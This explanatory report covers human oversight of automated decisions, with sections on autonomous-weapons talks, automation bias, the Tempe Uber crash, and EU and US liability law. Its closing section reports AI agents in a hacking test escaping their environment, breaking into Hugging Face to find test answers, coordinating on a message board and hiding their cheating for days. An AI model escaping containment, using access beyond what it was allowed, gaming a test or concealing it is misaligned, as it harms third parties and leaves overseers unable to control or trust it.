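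But dividing the work can separate knowledge from responsibility, as in the case of the programmers and the commanders. This happens if the monitoring team understands the model and the risk owner only signs its reports. At least one person needs both the knowledge and the responsibility, and the risk owner is the obvious candidate. A company could test whether she understands the model by asking her to explain, without her staff in the room, where it is most likely to fail and what she would do about it.

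The code applies to companies that develop models, but a bank could borrow the idea. It might make its head of lending responsible for the risk of wrongful refusals, give her the power to suspend the agent, and have internal auditors report to the board on how she handles the risk. The business owners in the valley would then know whom to ask about a refusal.

### Human control in weapons policy

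At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They put off deciding whether it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

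The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

The experts' own draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), uses a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves room for governments to continue the dispute between Asaro and Roorda. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates whether this wording allows people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Türkiye thinks indirect control is enough. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that references to control in the experts' 2026 report do not require "constant direct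 human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account supports Türkiye's position on constant control. But under their account, a government could not satisfy the rule just by having an officer approve a mission. The weapon would have to respond to the considerations that matter where the officer sent it, and someone would have to understand the weapon well enough to know whether it could. Parts of the draft come close to requiring this. The draft bans the use of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it calls for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) regards these provisions as a way of putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

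Governments find it easier to agree that machines cannot be responsible. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the fact that the draft still rules out transferring responsibility and accountability to machines. The law of war already places its duties on states and individuals. According to ThePrint, the chair said that some delegations nevertheless want new rules to bridge supposed gaps in accountability. Stating that people remain responsible would not close such a gap by itself, because it does not ensure that an officer understands the weapon she is using.

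The most specific endorsement of human control by the United States and China came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but would still allow a president to decide in a few minutes with only a computer's warning to go on and no way to tell whether it is false.

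## The human reviewer: when approving a machine's decision is a real decision

A human reviewer is a person who must approve a machine's output or may override it. Every day, a reviewer can be in much the same position as a president with only a computer's warning to go on. Suppose the loan officer gets 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each, and she approves almost all of them. Whether she is deciding anything depends on what she would have done with a bad recommendation. Her approvals alone don't show that, because the recommendations may all have been good.

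### What a reviewer needs

Approving a recommendation is a real decision only if the reviewer could have found a good reason to reject it and acted on that reason. For this she needs five things:

- Information. She can see the facts that matter to the case, ideally including some that the machine did not have.
- Competence. She can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and knows where the machine tends to go wrong.
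- Time. She can look at the file for long enough to use what she knows.
- Authority. If she refuses, her refusal takes effect.
- No penalty for refusing. Disagreeing with the machine in good faith doesn't cost her pay, standing or legal protection.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the others can be useless. A bank might train its loan officer well, show her every document and let her overrule the system, but require a page of written reasons each time she overrules it and none when she agrees with it. If she had 200 files to review a day, she would soon stop overruling it.

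Time is often the scarcest of the five. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

People with the authority to override a machine can do harm if they lack the information to judge its decision. In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They overrode an automatic safety system that was working, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

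### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has all five may not use them. One reason is automation bias, which takes two forms. A loan officer may follow a recommendation even though the file in front of her contradicts it, or she may miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Neither requires the reviewer to be lazy. If a system is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every file carefully will find nothing wrong in 98 of every 100, and most people's attention drifts when they keep finding nothing. Relying on an accurate system is also sensible up to a point, just as people trust a spreadsheet without recalculating it by hand. Reliance becomes a bias when the reviewer checks less than the stakes and the system's known errors call for.

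Elish describes aviation research that found pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not understand what was happening, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The machine does the routine work, and a person who has had little to do for hours must take over in an emergency, which people do badly. Engineers call this the handoff problem.

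### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take control if the system failed.

According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by America's National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere but at a crossing, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators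 had occasionally encountered people doing so.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false, and to leave the emergency to the operator. After that second, if the software could no longer prevent the crash, it was not allowed to brake at full force just to make the crash less severe. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off to avoid possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that the Volvo system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

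Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before the collision, and a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped.

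As a reviewer, Vasquez could see the road, had the training and authority to take over, and had just enough time to do so. There is no sign that Uber would have punished her for braking. But she could use that time only if she was watching when it came, after many uneventful trips. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and found that Uber had neither properly recognised the risk nor taken effective measures against it. An employer who gives someone a task that people predictably fail at has to plan for the failure. Uber had instead cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it did not supervise them adequately, although it had the means to, such as a camera facing them.

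### How the blame was allocated

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

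The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Prosecutors do assign blame, and they had declined to bring criminal charges against Uber as a corporation but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers also disputed part of the story, saying that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

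Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the technology's reputation, although she had only limited control over the system. American aviation rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even as computers have taken over more of the flying.

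Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, the blame went mainly to the manufacturer. Elish suggests several reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The machine had clearly not worked as designed, and the operators could learn this only from patients who reported pain. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident in which the machine worked as designed and a person nearby could apparently have stopped it.

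Elish wrote about Tempe before the NTSB finished its investigation, and the findings fit her concept only in part. She defines it as blame that falls on someone with limited control, but Vasquez was culpable because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The concept better describes how criminal punishment stopped with Vasquez, although Uber's managers had more control than she did over the braking software, the number of operators and the supervision. After the crash, the company changed the software so that the Volvo brakes stayed on. A court can be right to convict the operator even when the people who designed her job are not held responsible enough.

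### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Governments often require human oversight of algorithms, assuming that people can provide it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, tested that assumption by surveying 41 policies from around the world and comparing their requirements with the research then available. Some policies prohibited decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected. They often followed bad recommendations, and when they overrode the algorithm, they frequently made the decisions less accurate.

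Green's more troubling conclusion was that the policies could do harm. Promising that an official will check each decision makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and then lets the agency and its supplier blame the official for the algorithm's mistakes.

More recent experiments have found similar results to the older studies behind that survey. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of similar quality, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. With no advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even when they thought the advice was poor.

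Professionals may not do much better. In an experiment reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

Discrimination is especially hard for a reviewer to detect because it often cannot be seen in a single case. A loan officer who looks at one refused applicant sees irregular income and a short credit history, which might justify a refusal. She would have to compare many files to discover that the system excuses the same weaknesses in other applicants. These experiments therefore show less about whether she would notice that the system had misread a tax return, which she could check against the document.

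### Fear of blame

A reviewer also has to think about what happens to her if she is wrong. She can say that the system advised her if she approves a bad recommendation, but she alone is responsible if she overrides a good one.

Suppose the loan officer expects 1 unit of blame for wrongly following the system and 3 units for wrongly overriding it. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that its recommendation is wrong, her expected blame is *p* for following it and 3 × (1 − *p*) for overriding it. Overriding is safer for her only when *p* is above 0.75. So if she is 70% sure that the system is wrong, she is safer following it, even though the bank would do better if she overrode it.

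There is evidence that people judge reviewers this way. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a version where the patient had a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist fared little better than with no AI.

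The jurors' reaction may be fair. If a system flags a bleed, a careful doctor should look again, and one who doesn't is more to blame than one who had no warning. But doctors must often disagree with a system that raises many false alarms, and a lawsuit follows only when the disagreement turns out badly. Jurors never see the patients whom the radiologist spared an unnecessary procedure. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them less inclined to side against the radiologist.

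The study measured mock jurors' opinions, not doctors' behavior, but a radiologist who knew of the result would have a reason to report every abnormality the system flagged. A hospital could weaken that incentive by recording why she disagrees with the system and judging her on those reasons as well as the outcome. A bank could review a sample of the decisions in which the loan officer follows the system as strictly as it reviews her overrides, so that following the system no longer protects her.

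### Measuring the human share

Since a reviewer can be present without making much difference, it would be useful to measure the difference she makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on information theory. They divide the uncertainty left in the outcome once the machine's part is known by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

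Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, Y is the machine's part, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with only two possibilities, one of which has probability *p*:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when both possibilities are equally likely, as with a fair coin, and 0 when one of them is certain. The officer's share would be 0 if anyone who knew the system's recommendations could predict every loan decision, and 1 if the recommendations didn't help predict the decisions at all.

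Suppose the system recommends approving half of the applications and refusing the other half, and the officer overrides 2% of each kind at random. Half of the applicants still get loans, so the total uncertainty is 1. Once we know the recommendation, the only uncertainty left is whether she overrode it, which has a probability of 0.02. The formula then gives 0.11 + 0.03, or about 0.14. If she overrides 20%, the result is about 0.72.

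| Share of recommendations overridden | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The officer in the last row reverses every recommendation. She also gets no share under this measure, because she is as predictable as an officer who accepts them all.

Douer and Meyer use the measure to estimate how much an ideal reviewer would contribute. Their example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final choice. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the weapon is, and has some information that it lacks. When the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, her share falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as good, her share is close to zero, because a rational person would nearly always defer to it. Her share rises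 again if she and the designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because she then has a reason to overrule the machine even when it is better at identifying targets.

The result is a reason not to assume that someone controls a process because she has been put at the end of it. In this model, it also makes no difference whether the operator must approve an attack or may only veto it, as long as she considers every case. But a reviewer who is ill or overwhelmed does not consider every case, and the model leaves out time pressure.

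However, the measure has a serious flaw, because careless overrides raise the score as much as wise ones. Suppose two officers each review 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100, split evenly between approvals and refusals. Both have a human share of 0.29, however many of their overrides are correct.

| | Careful officer | Careless officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 | 5 |
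| Right recommendations spoiled | 20 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 190 |

The careful officer reduces mistakes from 100 to 40, while the careless one, who picks files at random, nearly doubles them. An officer who tossed a coin for every file would get a perfect score of 1.

The measure can also undervalue a good reviewer. In the full version of the measure, the machine's part includes all the data it took in. The officer might read the same accounts as the system and consistently apply a stricter rule of her own. Anyone with those accounts could then predict her decisions, so her share would be zero even though her rule changes who gets a loan.

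Douer and Meyer present the score as a measure of causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to the outcome, and it is useful if read that way. If a reviewer's score is close to zero, the bank has good reason to ask what she is there for. A high score shows only that she changes the outcomes. To find out whether she improves them, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong.

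### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

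Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". European regulators try to prevent this in their guidance. An organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance does not explicitly cover whether she had enough time or was free to disagree, so a court would still have to work that out from the facts.

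In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, and it gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would be unprotected, because the agency would owe her no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give her one.

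The ruling makes it harder to use a reviewer as a formality. If the loan officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score from an outside agency, her signature doesn't prove that she made the decision. The ruling sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. A very low override rate is some evidence of strong reliance, but it could also mean that the officer checked each file and agreed.

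Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems and places duties on their developers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. A developer must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
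- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the deployer to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time for each file, but neither article limits caseloads or protects reviewers from penalties for disagreeing. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a reviewer can know that her attention drifts and still be unable to stop it.

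These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that year lawmakers passed a package of amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Both laws protect individuals, not companies, so a baker who trades under her own name is covered when a bank scores her credit, but the same bakery set up as a company may not be.

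### Making the institution prove that review works

Green proposes instead to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The proposal puts the burden on the people who choose the system, set the caseload and write the rules on overrides, because their decisions largely determine whether the reviewer's needs are met. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to show before the crash that a single operator could stay alert for a whole shift, even though plenty of research already suggested otherwise.

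Evidence about how well people review machine decisions is hard to collect. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so it cannot tell from its ordinary records how many refusals were mistakes. It could add test files with known errors to the reviewing officer's queue and count how many she catches, along with how many correct recommendations she overturns. The test files would have to resemble the system's real errors, and the officer would have to be unable to tell which files were tests. A bank could also inflate the results by running the test in a quiet week, when the officer has more time for each file.

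Some review is also worth having even if it does not improve accuracy. An applicant who wants to explain that her income dropped because she was ill needs a person who will listen and can change the result. If tests show that the loan officer does not make routine decisions more accurate, the bank could stop asking her to approve 200 files a day and have her hear appeals from people it has refused. She would then have time for each case and would learn information the system did not have.

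Green wrote about governments, and a private bank does not need democratic approval to buy software, but a financial regulator could still ask it for the same evidence. Asking for this evidence would delay some useful systems. A regulator might also demand proof of good review from a bank that uses AI while never testing the unaided judgement of loan officers at other banks. The fairest comparison is between the mistakes people make with the system and those they make without it.

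### Oversight before the agent acts

Case-by-case review becomes impractical when an AI agent takes many small actions without stopping. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a professor who leads a research group. She might as well write the replies herself if she has to approve each one, but if she only looks at monthly statistics, she will find out about problems too late.

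The damage may also be invisible in any single action. The agent declines one student's request for a meeting because the slot has gone, and another's because it came at short notice. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, whom the professor has a duty to supervise. The refusals in the valley were similar, since a reviewer who saw only one of the sixty files might well have approved that refusal.

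Baum and colleagues propose that the professor should do much of her oversight in advance, by writing what they call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. The agent works within the agenda, and she revises it after inspecting what the agent did over time. In the example, she would discover that she had never told the agent how much supervision matters to her.

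For this to work, the agenda must express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, she must be able to compare the agent's record with it, and her revisions must reach the agent quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet these conditions. They conclude that people should wait to deploy a high-risk agent until they can oversee it effectively. They argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14, but leave open whether an agent that fails their standard would break the law.

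Baum and colleagues hold that the professor must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, and she had no such chance if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues borrow a reply from Kiener's earlier work. The professor may have had no chance to respond at the moment of the harm, but she had one beforehand, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. If the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody had anticipated, she owes the author an account of those precautions. She is to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

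This suits agents much better than a duty to watch every action, and it asks people to think about a policy without time pressure, which they are reasonably good at. But inspecting the agent's record is still a form of review, so the professor needs the information, competence and time to do it. After a few months without problems, she is as likely to skim the record as the loan officer is to skim her files. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", which looks like control without providing any. Test cases would help here too. The professor could plant a few requests that the agent ought to pass on to her, and see whether it does and whether she notices when it doesn't.

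Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person supervising her own agents, and say it would need more work to cover shared oversight or an institution that acts as principal. A bank involves both. The loan officer may write the lending policy, but the technology department decides what the agent records, and her manager decides how many hours she has to read it. She can fairly be asked to answer for the policy, but she can answer for inspecting the agent's records only as far as the department and her manager enable her to do it.

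## Who answers in law when software acts

A loan officer who has no time to inspect her agent's records cannot fairly be held responsible for what she would have found in them. People the agent harms may still have a legal claim, because a court can order a company to pay without deciding that anyone there deserves blame. What they have to prove depends on the type of claim they bring.

### Four routes to liability

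Suppose a supermarket has a floor-cleaning robot that runs on AI software. After an update, it drives into a shopper and breaks her wrist.

She could sue the supermarket or the robot's maker for negligence. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable business would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury. She has a good case if the supermarket sent the robot out among customers without a trial run, but she will probably lose if both companies tested the update thoroughly and still missed the fault.

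Vicarious liability would help her if an employee was careless. If a technician skipped the trial run against orders, for example, the supermarket must pay for his mistake whether or not its managers did anything wrong. But it applies only when a person committed a wrong at work, and the robot doesn't count as a person. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, wrote in 2006 that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

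Under strict product liability, a person injured by a robot would have to prove that the robot was defective, roughly meaning less safe than people may reasonably expect, and that the defect caused the injury. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Prosecutors could also bring criminal charges, but for most serious crimes they must prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody at either company meant the robot to hit her, so nobody committed a crime that requires intent to injure.

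| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Result if the company itself was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, too little care, and foreseeable harm as a result | It usually wins |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong that an employee committed at work | It pays for the employee's wrong |
| Strict product liability | A defect, and harm as a result | It pays, unless it has a special defence |
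| Crime of intent | A forbidden act, with the required intent or knowledge | No conviction |

Even in negligence, a person can be liable without being morally at fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking her instructor's kneecap. She was doing her best, but the English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said she was legally liable though not morally at fault, because she was insured and the risk should fall on her. By the same reasoning, a bank could not excuse poor supervision of its AI agent by pointing out that its staff were new to the technology.

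The sixty businesses in the valley were refused loans, but nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and a bank normally has no duty to lend to anyone. Unless the refusals broke a specific law, such as a ban on discrimination, the owners may have no claim for money, though the bank would still owe them an explanation.

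### Rules against blaming the machine

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, as another page of the site correctly stated. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

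In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was ordinary negligence, so the tribunal did not have to decide what kind of agent a chatbot is. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning could easily apply to a bank. If a bank's AI lending agent promised a baker a review in June, and she lost money by relying on that promise, the bank could hardly say that the agent, rather than the bank, had made it.

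California added a similar rule to its Civil Code through AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as the law is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent caused the harm by itself, but it doesn't make anyone liable. A claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and a defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen what the agent would do. The foreseeability argument is better than the barred one because the company has to support it with evidence about what it tested and what it knew.

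A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users could check the summaries and knew not to trust AI blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, a security expert, compares Google to a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints, rather than a phone company, which only carries other people's words. A search engine that lists links is closer to the phone company, but it chooses the words when it rewrites what it finds.

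Google's argument about checking also fails because the person harmed by a false claim can't make readers check it before they believe it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, for example, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Only Google can stop its system from producing that claim.

The ruling could be expensive. Schneier estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second by applying an error rate of about 10% to more than five trillion searches a year. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody, but a company with billions of readers could face many claims even if harmful errors are very rare.

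Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to describing agents in human terms, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that if someone told a tool to do something and it did, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He opposed new laws for now, preferring to enforce existing ones.

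His remarks are not a legal ruling, but the FTC can act on them. To show that a business practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh it. The agency does not have to prove intent. By the end of September, it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

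Ferguson has not always favoured holding developers liable. In 2024 he opposed an FTC penalty against Rytr, whose AI writing tool customers could use to produce fake reviews. The two positions are compatible, since the FTC can instead pursue a customer who orders a fake review, while a company that runs its own agent has nobody else to blame. But his comparison with tools is less helpful when an agent finds a harmful way to meet a harmless goal, because nobody told it to do what it did.

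### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union has had common rules on defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Lawmakers wrote them with physical goods in mind, and lawyers long disagreed about whether they covered software. A directive adopted in 2024 counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a business.

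The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product or sells one under its own brand. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a business that puts its name on someone else's AI agent is therefore liable as its manufacturer. The company that built the underlying model may also be liable if the model was a defective component. Anyone who later substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim against the importer.

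Under the directive, a bank that only buys and uses an agent is not liable as a manufacturer, whereas the ruling against Air Canada made the deployer pay. A patient injured by a hospital's AI system might have a strict liability claim against the developer and a negligence claim against the hospital.

Suppose a diabetic has an insulin pump that uses AI to set her doses, and it gives her an overdose. Under the new rules, she still has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She cannot examine the software herself, so the directive makes this easier in several ways:

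- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

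The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Matthias argued that the maker of a learning machine may lack control over what it learns after the sale. Under the directive, a court assessing a product's safety must consider its ability to keep learning. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the software, for example through updates. The insulin pump's maker cannot avoid a claim just by showing that the pump learned the dangerous dose from the patient's own data.

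But part of his problem returns, because a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is what the most advanced knowledge would have revealed, which is much stricter than asking what the company knew. Even so, the victim of an undiscoverable fault may get nothing, and the makers of new kinds of AI system are the most likely to use this defence.

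The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim. Only individuals can claim, and a contract cannot exclude the manufacturer's liability to them. A baker who lost a loan because of a defective agent could not use the directive, even if she could prove the defect, because her loss would be purely financial.

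### The rules that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm that the product rules don't cover. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's output. Someone who suspected that a credit-scoring system had discriminated against her would have had a better chance of proving it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

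On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split in the European Parliament over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said people call "cheap, dangerous junk" rather than innovation. She wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI.

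The centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, said the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission agrees that it does, at least for autonomous agents. Interviewed by Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, listed several members of Parliament who see gaps in the Act. They include Axel Voss, who has criticised how the Commission enforces it.

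Kokalari is right that companies already have many duties to learn, some of which do not apply yet. But the AI Act mainly lets regulators investigate and fine companies, and fines do not compensate anyone. The two kinds of law can support each other, since a developer that breaks the AI Act's safety rules may find it harder to defend against a product claim. Neither helps the baker, who would have to prove fault under national law, with no special help in getting evidence from the bank or the agent's developer.

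### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal briefing, describes a test environment cut off from the internet except for one controlled link, with the models' cybersecurity safeguards reduced. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they expected to find answers to the test.

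Chris Painter, METR's president, later told the United States Senate how many agents were involved. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating.

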